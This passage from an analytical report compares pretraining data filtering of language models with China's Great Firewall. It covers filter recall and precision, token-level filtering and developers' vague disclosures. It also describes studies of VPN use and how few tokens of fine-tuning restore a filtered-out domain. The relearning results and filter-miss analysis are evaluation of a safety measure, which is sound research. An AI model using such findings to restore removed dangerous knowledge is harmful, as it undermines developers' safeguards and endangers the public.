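The two-stage filter added 0.83 per cent to the training computation. About 70 per cent of that addition went on building the filter, mostly on generating examples for the classifier. The rest, about 0.25 per cent of the training computation, went on scanning the corpus, so a developer who reuses a finished filter needs much less computation. Filtering's share looks larger in machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Some of the filtering hours may have gone on word look-ups, which don't need such expensive chips.

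Labelling every document with a large language model would cost far more. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, estimate that doing this for a widely used educational web corpus would cost about $46 million at Google's prices for its Gemini Flash model. They instead used the large model to label a sample and trained cheaper classifiers on those labels, much as O'Brien and colleagues did.

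### What a 1 per cent miss leaves behind

Suppose that a corpus contains 500 billion tokens and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 500 million, belong to the target domain. A filter with 99 per cent recall removes 495 million of these and leaves the rest:

500 billion × 0.001 × 0.01 = 5 million tokens

The web documents that O'Brien and colleagues used averaged about 1,200 tokens, so 5 million tokens is roughly 4,000 documents. They would make up only 0.001 per cent of the remaining corpus, but the model would still train on all of them. At 98 per cent recall, there would be twice as many.

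Recall is the same whether these 4,000 documents all repeat the same introductory facts or each supply a different step of a procedure. The documents a filter misses are also unlikely to be a random sample of the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues built their list from research papers, so it is more likely to miss a description in everyday language than another research paper.

Li and colleagues wanted a corpus with nothing American schools teach after fifth grade, when pupils are about eleven, so that they could study how a model learns new things. Letting almost none of that material through took several filters. They removed documents with too many words that people usually learn after age twelve, ran two classifiers over the rest, and then deleted anything with advanced mathematical notation. Because models can learn facts from a few mentions, they also dropped documents containing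 terms typical of later grades.

On a test set of school reading materials, the filter let through none of the advanced texts. On a separate collection of 6,000 advanced passages, it let through 2.48 per cent, or about 149, and a manual check found advanced concepts in only three of them. But the filter kept just 35 to 42 per cent of the elementary texts it should have kept. Li and colleagues describe this as putting precision first, because they measure precision on the text the filter keeps. The other filters here are measured on the text they remove, and by that measure this filter has very high recall but lower precision.

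They could discard this much because the web had more elementary text than they needed. A developer who wants a model to know ordinary virology can't discard more than half of the text on it so easily, because there is less of it and the details matter.

### Removing words instead of documents

The boundary is hard to draw partly because useful and unwanted text often appear in the same document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of a passage about a water-saving hydroponic farm that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A document filter must either delete the whole passage or keep that sentence. Similarly, the Great Firewall must block or allow an encrypted site as a whole. Keeping the sentence can matter, because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short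 phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving the rest of biology in. They compared two ways of doing this:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context for what comes after them, but training ignores its errors in predicting those words. It is never corrected towards producing them.
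- With removal, the developer also replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking keeps the sentences whole, but the model may still learn something about a medical word from seeing it in context. Removing the word prevents this but leaves gaps in the training text.

Either way, someone has to label individual tokens, because existing data rarely has labels that fine. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" is labelled, not just "catheter". They then trained a small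 classifier on these labels. It reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which one is meant may come later.

Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than deleting whole documents. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, 50 of them medical. Deleting the document removes all 50 but has a precision of 5 per cent. A careless token filter that marks 100 tokens, including all 50 medical ones, has the same recall and a precision of 50 per cent.

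Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering a corpus at many thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and training a model with 521 million weights on each version. They judged the filters by how well the models predicted new text. High error on medical papers meant good recall, and low error on biology papers meant good precision. Among filters that raised the error on medical papers equally, token filters raised the error on biology papers less than document filters did.

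The token filters won even though their classifier was the less accurate of the two. Rathi and Radford measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On web text, the document classifier scored 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89. Even a document classifier that labels every document correctly can remove a lot of useful text, because its labels identify which documents are medical but not how much of each one is.

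The best token classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added more errors, the filter quickly became less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold so that the filter removes more, then train a larger model, which can learn the retained domain from what is left. But heavier filtering made the models worse at everything. These experiments also used small models and a boundary much easier to draw than the one between vaccine research and weapons research.

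### Choosing by subject or by use

Removing tokens is more precise, but a classifier still selects them by subject. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which only approximates the text that makes a model better at medicine. It could miss a passage that improves this ability without looking medical, or remove one that is full of medical terms but adds nothing.

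Other developers' filters are no better at identifying what a text would help someone do. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping out harmful content. Most of these strategies filter text by where it comes from, how closely it resembles good writing or how offensive its words are.

The Chinese censors of the early 2010s wanted to prevent collective action, but they too removed posts by subject, apparently because a post's subject was easier to judge than its likely effect. A filter's designer has the same difficulty judging the likely effect of a paper on viruses. But the censors' subjects were much narrower, such as an arrest or a rush to buy salt, and held people's attention for only a few days. A biology filter permanently covers an entire field, some of whose vocabulary is also used by doctors, historians and sports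 reporters. Filtering by subject therefore removes more harmless text from training data than the censors' rule removed from public discussion.

A narrower rule would remove a text based on how it treats its subject. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to build such a rule in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They sorted web pages into safe, topical and toxic across five areas of harm, including self-harm, illegal activity and hate. A topical page, such as a guide to recovering from an eating disorder, discusses something harmful without promoting it, while a toxic page encourages the harm or explains how to do it.

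By their count, about 10.6 per cent of pages in FineWeb, a large and widely used web corpus, were topical and 3.9 per cent were toxic. A filter that perfectly identified and removed every page about the five subjects would take out roughly 14.5 per cent of the corpus, and only about 27 per cent of the removed pages would be toxic.

The small classifier they trained to tell the difference had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages overall, but the results varied a lot between areas:

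| Toxic content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Many of the false positives were pages that only reported harm, such as a news story quoting one person's hateful remarks about another. A page that endorses the remarks uses the same words for a different purpose. A language model with detailed instructions labelled the test pages and made the same mistake, so the table shows how closely the classifier matched imperfect labels. Measured against human experts' labels, the instructed model had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. The instructions also worked badly outside the model they were written for, and with one other model, recall fell to 0.03.

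Researchers at Anthropic tried a similar rule on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They scored documents for harmfulness and compared six kinds of classifier. A large language model following written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They instead used a small model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

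They then trained models from scratch with and without the filtered documents. Filtering at their chosen threshold lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's margin above guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology.

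This is encouraging for a narrower rule, but two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and the classifier may not have been detecting harm. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test it on, so they had a language model write some. The harmful ones answered questions about weapons-related science, and the harmless ones answered ordinary questions in chemistry and biology. The two groups differ in subject as well as in harm, so a classifier could score well by recognising the subject. Matched pairs, like the two versions of the vaccine page, would directly test whether it detects harm.

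Another of their results shows the risk of relying on invented documents. The large model had performed best on these, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on what the small model had flagged, the filter stopped working, and accuracy on dangerous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the invented documents, and that harm is hard to define in written instructions.

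So far, a narrower rule works best where harmful pages look different from harmless ones, as pornography does from health advice, and worst where they differ mainly in the writer's attitude. Better language models will probably improve on these results, since Mendu and colleagues' classifier had only 149 million weights.

That improvement would carry a political risk, because methods for making models safe are also useful to censors, as Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*. A keyword filter can remove a particular fact or event from a corpus, but removing a viewpoint takes a filter based on a language model. By their argument, a developer who builds a filter that separates text endorsing an idea from text reporting it has also built what a government would need to remove the endorsements. Ball and Hackemann do not test how well such a filter would work, and the weak results for ideological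 harm suggest that in 2025 a small classifier would have removed a lot of reporting along with the opinions.

### What developers say about their own filters

Outsiders can seldom check which rule a commercial developer uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that descriptions of filtering have become vaguer. Some earlier developers released their filtering code and data, while later reports often give only general statements. Their example is the 2024 report on Google's Gemma models, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and little else. They found no mention of a strategy for filtering out harmful content for ten of the model families they surveyed, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

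By August 2025 several leading companies had said publicly that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these statements gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. O'Brien also wrote online that he had seen little about data filtering from the developers of open models. Those developers have the most reason to filter, since they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

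OpenAI's wording has hardly changed since. In the system card for GPT-5 (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI said it used its Moderation API, a content-screening tool, and safety classifiers to "help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". In the card for GPT-5.6 (2026), it mentions only safety classifiers, which now "help prevent or reduce" the use of such content. This is more realistic, as no filter has perfect recall. But explicit content is the only harmful material either card names, and neither gives a removal rate or an error rate. In a summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI reports more than a million hours of video and describes the audiovisual material as "filtered for quality and safety".

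Chen and colleagues at Anthropic disclosed much more, including the methods that failed, the threshold and the effect on test scores. But they were describing an experiment, and they did not say what share of the documents the filter removed.

There is also a limit to how open a developer can be. Checking a filter's precision requires seeing the documents it removed, but if the filter works, those documents are a ready-made collection of the text its designers wanted to keep out of reach. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the documents that the word list had removed, so anyone can compare the two and look for mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

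## Measuring how much a small cost deters people

People in China can get around the Great Firewall with a VPN that costs a few dollars a month and takes minutes to set up. Roberts argues in *Censored* that even small obstacles like this are enough to deter most people. Her argument depends on most people having little interest in political news and plenty of other things to read. It also depends on ignorance, since people who don't know that the government has hidden something don't look for it.

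Put simply, a person crosses the Firewall only if

expected value of what is on the other side > cost of crossing

A reader who expects a blocked newspaper to be worth $1 a month won't spend $3 a month on a VPN to read it. Someone who has never heard of the newspaper expects nothing from it and won't use even a free VPN to read it. Low VPN use alone therefore doesn't show whether the cost is too high or the expected value too low, so researchers have had to find cases where only one of them changed.

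### Who knows about the Firewall and who crosses it

Roberts analysed a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers. According to a summary of *Censored* that she reviewed, 60 per cent of them had ever used the internet. Of those, 52 per cent knew that the Firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Only 5 per cent of all respondents had ever crossed it. Out of every 100 people, 40 had never used the internet, 29 had used it but didn't know about the Firewall or how to get around it, about 26 knew but had never crossed, and 5 had crossed. Among internet users, slightly more people stayed behind the Firewall out of ignorance than out of unwillingness.

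When interviewers asked people who knew about the Firewall why they hadn't crossed it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. In her testimony, Roberts says the people who did cross were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest. She calls the Firewall a regressive tax because it burdens people with the least money and skill the most.

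People may not tell an interviewer that they are afraid. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* finds that many Chinese respondents hide their political opinions, and cites an analysis of 21 studies in which people in autocracies overstated their support for the government by 14 percentage points. Someone who is scared to use a VPN could also be scared to admit that fear, and people who do use one have a reason to deny it.

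Records of what people do online avoid this problem. In 2014, Twitter was blocked in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and Roberts and William Hobbs compared the number of users in each place who tagged their tweets with their location. In a sample of about 1 per cent of all tweets, they found some 1,600 such users a day on the mainland and 900 in Hong Kong. Scaled up, that is about 160,000 people on the mainland, or 0.026 per cent of its internet users, and 90,000 in Hong Kong, or 1.7 per cent. (The summary of *Censored* gives 0.2 per cent for the mainland, but that would mean over a million people a day.) Fewer than half of the mainland users had set their accounts to Chinese, so many were probably foreigners.

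The Firewall doesn't account for the whole gap. Mainland users' friends are already on Weibo, and *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?* (2013) suggests that culture, as well as blocking, may keep people on domestic sites. Hong Kong is a good comparison because it shares much of the mainland's culture, but its people have long had closer ties to the outside world.

### Slow pages and late deletions

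The slowing of Google's services gives some idea of how much friction can deter people. The government let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google's social network, and Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2013. None of the students Roberts interviewed in 2010 had downloaded a VPN to keep using Google, though a few put up with the delays as a form of protest.

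It is hard to say how much of that fall came from slowness. The government had also blocked the Hong Kong site where Google was sending its mainland users, China Unicom had dropped Google from its search platform, and some observers thought Google was already losing to Baidu.

Weekends offer a cleaner test because fewer censors work then, so sensitive posts stay up longer. In her dissertation, Roberts examined online discussion of 120 Tibetan self-immolations between 2011 and 2013 and found that it lasted longer when the event fell on a weekend. Protesters seem unlikely to have chosen the day to suit the censors' shifts, so weekend and weekday events should otherwise be similar. The main doubt is that readers also have more free time on weekends and might talk for longer whatever the censors do.

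### Why threats are kept for prominent people

A threat works only if people know about it, and Roberts thinks this is a serious drawback of using fear to censor. In one study, described in the summary of *Censored*, she paired similar social media users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had removed. Those whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the same subject and to complain about censorship. In another study, she had people try to open an online article. Some of them got a page saying it had been removed, and afterwards they were more likely to keep reading about the topic and less likely to support internet regulation.

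No one in either study faced a threat of prison, so the studies show that visible censorship annoys people when no punishment follows. A credible threat of arrest might well silence the same users. But the government would have to threaten hundreds of millions of people, most of whom weren't looking for the forbidden material, and doing so would reveal to them that it exists.

A threat reveals little new to journalists and activists, because they already deal with censors, who are often their own editors. Silencing one of them also keeps information from a large audience. This explains why, as Roberts finds, punishment is concentrated on people with a following, even though the laws are vague enough to use against anyone.

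### Free access for Beijing students

If cost were the main thing keeping people behind the Firewall, they should cross it once the cost is gone. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the best in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get around censorship and gave a random two thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market. It normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself.

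Over four months, they also encouraged a randomly chosen two thirds of the students, some with the tool and some without it, to read foreign news. This produced four groups, one of which got neither the tool nor the encouragement. The tool's server recorded which foreign sites its users visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on those students' memory or honesty.

Of the students who were offered the VPN without encouragement, 55 per cent activated it. The others had probably seen the offer. When the researchers used the same channels to offer 100 students a subscription to a Chinese video service, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Over a quarter of the students who activated the VPN hardly used it. The rest spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news, and fewer than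 5 per cent of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

Multiplying these shares gives

0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

so at most about 2 in every 100 students with free, fast access became regular readers of foreign news. Chen and Yang couldn't see what students read on Twitter or searched for on Google, since those sites encrypt their traffic. Some political reading may have escaped them, but the time students spent on foreign sites didn't rise when sensitive news broke.

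For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and showed how differently they covered sensitive events. These had almost no effect on what students read. For the next two months, the newsletters contained four quizzes, which paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool now read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

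The students kept reading after the quizzes ended in March 2016. Those who had received both the tool and the quizzes spent 3.4 minutes more a week on the newspaper's site than those who had received only the tool, counting students who never activated it as zero. The difference was small, but even the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. The students' reading time more than doubled from its usual level in April 2016, when the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and others, made news.

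When the free subscriptions ran out in 2017, Chen and Yang offered everyone a subscription for $4.50 a month. About 23 per cent of the students who had received both the tool and the encouragement bought one, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those who had received neither.

Other effects were still there in April 2017, more than a year after the last quiz:

- On seven questions about recent events that the Chinese media had not covered, students who had received both gave about 0.9 more correct answers. On events the Chinese media had covered, they did no better than the others.
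- They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They predicted economic growth of 5.9 per cent for 2017, while the other students predicted 6.8 per cent.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. They were no more likely to say that they had joined a protest.

By then 24 per cent of the students had dropped out, though at similar rates in every group. Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding their views. They asked half the students outright whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The share without complete trust was 68.9 per cent by the first method and 69.7 per cent by the second. These students seem to have answered more freely than people in national surveys often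 do.

Fear probably hadn't kept the students from foreign news either. A payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade someone who expected to be punished, and most of the students used the tool to visit pornographic sites at least once, even though they had accepted terms that mentioned logging. They may have been less afraid because the tool came from a research project. Buying one from a stranger could feel riskier.

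### Low interest as a product of censorship

Roberts treats low interest in blocked news largely as something the government can exploit, but Chen and Yang's results suggest that the government also helps to create it. The students kept reading after the payments stopped, which would not be expected if they had simply found politics boring. They also came to think more highly of foreign news sites, trusted them more and would pay 34 per cent more than before for access.

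People who have never seen a newspaper have to guess whether it is worth reading, and those who guess too low never open it to find out. The Firewall keeps people from learning what blocked sites offer, so it can deter them long after they can afford to get around it. The students had to read the site for themselves to learn its value. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but his own newsletters did that and changed little.

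Chen and Yang admit that habit and the effort of visiting an unfamiliar site for the first time could each explain some of the lasting change. They also note that paying people to read a newspaper for two months might create new readers even in a country without censorship. So the experiment shows that exposure can raise demand for blocked news, but not how much of the low demand was due to censorship. Running the same quizzes in Taiwan or Hong Kong, with an unfamiliar but freely available newspaper, would give a rough idea of that share.

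The distinction matters for anyone trying to undo censorship. Chen and Yang measured how often students passed on what they had learned and found that having a well-informed roommate made a student only about 12 percentage points more likely to know about a sensitive event. They used these results to simulate how many students would know about the Panama Papers. Giving everyone free access raised the share by about 3 percentage points. Giving everyone encouragement as well raised it by a further 30 points, to 98 per cent. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, though it surely would. Even so, it suggests that a firewall that hardly anyone tries to cross could fail quickly if people learned what was behind it.

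### The Instagram block

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Until then, mainland users could open it without a VPN. The block made a service harder to reach when people already knew its value, which is almost the reverse of Chen and Yang's experiment.

Roberts and Hobbs studied what happened next using 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards. Anyone still posting from the mainland had to be using a VPN or something like it, so about 53 per cent were getting around the block. Heavy users, who received more likes and comments, were the most likely to stay. People who tag their location aren't typical, and some of them must already have had a VPN.

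But many people got a VPN that day. The app VPN Express went from 1,229th place in China's iPhone download rankings to sixth overnight. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that at one point users of an online forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. Roberts and Hobbs estimate that between 8 and 16 million people crossed the Firewall to keep using Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess how many users there were to begin with and how many of them tag their posts.

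Once these people had bypassed the firewall, they could reach everything else it blocked. The number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland increased more than sixfold on the day of the block, with no similar jump in Hong Kong, where people had at least as much reason to follow the protests. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. Few wrote about Hong Kong on their first day, but by the second they mentioned its politics about as often as established users did. Views of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply.

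Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the Twitter users discussing his death included about three times as many people who had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups had more than tripled that week, so the increase came from the number of newcomers, who were on average less political than other users.

The block still did much of what the government presumably wanted, because nearly half of the users left Instagram in the middle of the protests. This is a reason to be wary of the conclusion in the title of *Censorship is Futile* (2014). That study found that searches for circumvention tools jumped after sudden blocks in Pakistan and Turkey. This fits the Instagram case, but people who search for a tool may give up before installing it.

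### The COVID-19 crisis

A crisis can also lead people to bypass the Firewall without any new censorship. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines Twitter use after the government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The number of people posting in Chinese from mainland locations rose by up to 40 per cent, and remained about 10 per cent higher in the long run. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. If Twitter had 3.2 million users in China beforehand, as one estimate suggests, the long-term increase amounts to about 320,000 people.

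Daily views of Chinese Wikipedia, which the government had blocked since 2015, rose from 12.8 million in December 2019 to 14.7 million between mid-February and the end of April 2020. These figures include readers in Taiwan and elsewhere, so they are weaker evidence than the tweets. But some of the extra views went to pages unrelated to the virus, about dissidents and sensitive events in Chinese history.

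To check whether people stuck at home were simply reading more of everything, Chang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia in Italian, German, Persian and Russian. Readers of these editions also lived through early outbreaks but could open the site freely. They looked up more news too, but showed no similar interest in unrelated political subjects. Within China, Twitter use initially rose more in provinces where people moved about less, but it stayed high in later weeks, when changes in movement no longer explained it.

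### Why sudden changes send people across

The Beijing students and the Instagram users faced similar obstacles. Chen and Yang's tool was, if anything, easier to get, yet almost none of the students used it to read the news, while about half the Instagram users bypassed the block to get back to Instagram. The Instagram users noticed within hours that they had lost access to their friends and photographs, which no Chinese service could replace. A student who had never read the *New York Times* had no sense that she was missing anything.

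The pandemic also made information more valuable. News about an infection in your own city has no good substitute, and people had reason to suspect that the official version was incomplete. According to Roberts, surveys show a similar increase in VPN use in the days after the 2015 explosion at a chemical store in Tianjin. In a talk reported in Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she called this the "Achilles heel" of friction.

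A government that understands this will restrict access gradually. Google lost its Chinese users over several years of delays, and there was no single day when millions of them had to decide whether to get a VPN. From about November 2014, after the Instagram block, the authorities also made VPNs harder to use, though nobody outside the government knows whether the block was the reason.

A person who has installed a VPN to look at photographs can also use it to read banned articles with no further effort. Suddenly blocking something harmless can therefore do a censor more damage than leaving it alone.

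### Fear and friction in 2025 and 2026

Roberts's survey is more than ten years old, and the tools and penalties have changed since. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large underground market in "airports", subscription services that route a customer's traffic through servers abroad, and identifies 3,431 active ones. People can find them with an ordinary Chinese search engine and pay with Alipay or WeChat Pay, and the connection is often faster than a direct connection to an unblocked foreign site.

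Between October 2024 and January 2025, Habib and colleagues surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get around the Firewall. Those who relied only on airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. When asked how they chose a tool, 64 per cent of all respondents mentioned stability, 41 per cent speed and 37 per cent cost. Only 3.7 per cent mentioned safety, but they had to write it in because it wasn't among the listed answers.

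These customers are concerned about unreliable service, which points to friction. The government often shuts down airports, forcing their customers to find new ones. The people who run airports clearly face more danger. Many use money launderers to hide where their income comes from, and one payment page was disguised as a liquor and tobacco shop. The authorities seem to treat sellers roughly the way Roberts found they treat journalists, by putting pressure on the few people who supply many others. The higher fines in force since January 2026 also apply to companies, not readers.

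Crossing the Firewall no longer guarantees access to an open internet, either. Habib and colleagues tested 15 "airports" (paid proxy services for crossing the Firewall) and found that 12 blocked sites linked to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked foreign news outlets. A customer who only wants Netflix and ChatGPT might never notice. If airports commonly filter content this way, another Instagram block would expose fewer people to political news than the last one did, because many would cross the Firewall through airports that filter out that news.

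The authorities do sometimes punish ordinary people. Known arrests for sharing information about the coronavirus rose from 452 to 897 in the month to 1 April 2020, according to a count by Chinese Human Rights Defenders in Freedom House's *Coronavirus cover-ups, disinformation, netizen pushback*. The authorities punish sharing such information far more readily than reading it. The arrests were few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people who probably joined Twitter during the same crisis, but a few arrests can frighten many people who hear of them.

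This evidence still suggests that friction does more than fear to keep ordinary readers from blocked sites, though the case is weaker than it was in 2015. Habib and colleagues recruited through forums for people interested in circumvention, so everybody in their survey had already overcome whatever fear they felt. To find out how many others stay away because they are afraid, researchers would have to ask people who have never crossed, preferably with a list of statements like Chen and Yang's. They could also compare how many people try to cross in a province where police punish VPN users more often and in one where networks block more sites, which would help separate the effect of fear from that of friction.

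### Counting the people who try

In 2015, almost all urban Chinese internet users could have crossed the Firewall, but only about 8 per cent ever had. To measure what a barrier achieves, an assessor has to find out how many of the people it is meant to stop try to cross it. Counting only those who get across leaves out the people it deterred, and judging the Firewall by how easy it was to cross would have made it look useless.

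What people try to reach also matters. Chen and Yang's experiment was a moderate success if judged by how many students activated the tool, but close to a complete failure if judged by how many regularly read foreign news. The share of people deterred also changes over time. A measurement from August 2014 would have been badly wrong by October, so assessors need to measure again after a sudden block, a crisis, or a trial that lets people try what they have been missing.

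A filter on dangerous knowledge should be judged by the share of people wanting that knowledge who try to restore it, rather than the share of all users who do. The Chinese government can tolerate a few per cent of city dwellers reading foreign news, because it aims to keep the information from spreading widely. A developer who filters weapons research out of a model has to worry about the few people who want it badly. They resemble the Instagram users, who knew what they had lost, far more than the students who never opened a newspaper. If one user in 10,000 wants the missing knowledge and half of those try to restore it, only 0.005 per cent of all users try. The filter would then look effective even though it had failed to deter half of the people the developer is worried about.

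## Measuring how hard it is to restore what a filter removed

Getting past the Great Firewall costs a few dollars a month. There is no comparable figure for restoring biology knowledge to a model whose developer filtered it out, so researchers have to estimate how hard it is. Some compare the filtered model with weaker, unfiltered ones. Others train it on the missing subject until it catches up, or give it the missing text and test whether it can use the information. These methods can produce very different results for the same filter, mostly because they measure different things.

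### Compute slowdown

A filtered model usually knows something about the target domain, because some documents get past the filter and general knowledge covers part of the subject. To express how little it knows, one can look for an unfiltered model that is equally bad at the subject and compare what the two took to train. The ratio is the compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on the target domain

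Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfiltered models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have errors of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 when they predict medical text. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has an error of 3.5. An unfiltered model reaches the same error with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100. A developer can calculate the same ratio for the retained domain, where it should be close to 1.

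Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine. They trained unfiltered models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and used the relationship between error and compute to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's error. Their largest models used over 7,000 times that amount with token removal, and around 30 times with document filtering.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute in a series like this one grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 means that it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so Rathi and Radford probably had to extrapolate beyond the models they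 trained, and the 7,000 is less certain than the 30.

The models' answers to health questions differed in much the same way. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the answer from the model trained on filtered documents mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the answer from the one trained with token removal described botulism as an enlarged cell.

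The slowdown grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest this happens because small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from other text, while larger models go on to learn the facts of the subject, which a filtered model can't pick up elsewhere.

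Slowdowns from different papers are hard to compare. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with smaller models that had finished training. Roland and colleagues compared theirs with earlier stages of a single training run, and they report the inverse of the slowdown, so 1 means no loss. Their model scored 0.65 on one topic they had filtered out of a collection of children's stories, which is a slowdown of only about 1.5.

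Roland and colleagues also tested a filter that misses a lot. They tried to remove four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, but labelled only half the training data, so about half of the target documents stayed in. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, a slowdown of less than 1.2, so by this measure a filter with 50 per cent recall achieved very little. Starting late also weakens a filter. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, the filter was only about a tenth as effective as one applied throughout.

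Compute slowdown measures how much knowledge a model lacks, not how hard that knowledge is to restore. Most of the compute used to train a filtered model goes into learning grammar, arithmetic, history and everything else the filter left alone. Someone who wants to add medicine to the model doesn't have to repeat that training, so a slowdown of 7,000 can't be read as a measure of the compute needed to restore the subject.

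### Relearning the missing subject

To estimate how hard it is to restore a subject, researchers fine-tune the filtered model on text about that subject, test it at intervals, and count the tokens it needs to match an unfiltered model. They often divide this count by the number of pretraining tokens, because a million tokens is a much larger share of a tiny model's training data than of a large model's.

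O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest test of this kind that they knew of. They fine-tuned their models, which had 6.9 billion weights, for 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. This took 305 million tokens of specialised biology, or

305 million ÷ 550 billion = 0.055 per cent of pretraining

They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance up to that point, where the test ended. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. "Resistant up to 300 million tokens" can mean either that the model caught up at that point or that the researchers stopped testing there, so an assessor should ask to see the whole curve.

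Another result is much less reassuring. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the documents with the most medical content from a corpus, about 20 per cent of its tokens, then trained models on about 20 tokens per weight. The largest had 1.03 billion weights and was trained on 20.6 billion tokens. It matched its unfiltered counterpart's error on medical research papers after only 100,000 tokens of further training, which is about the length of a novel and 0.0005 per cent of pretraining.

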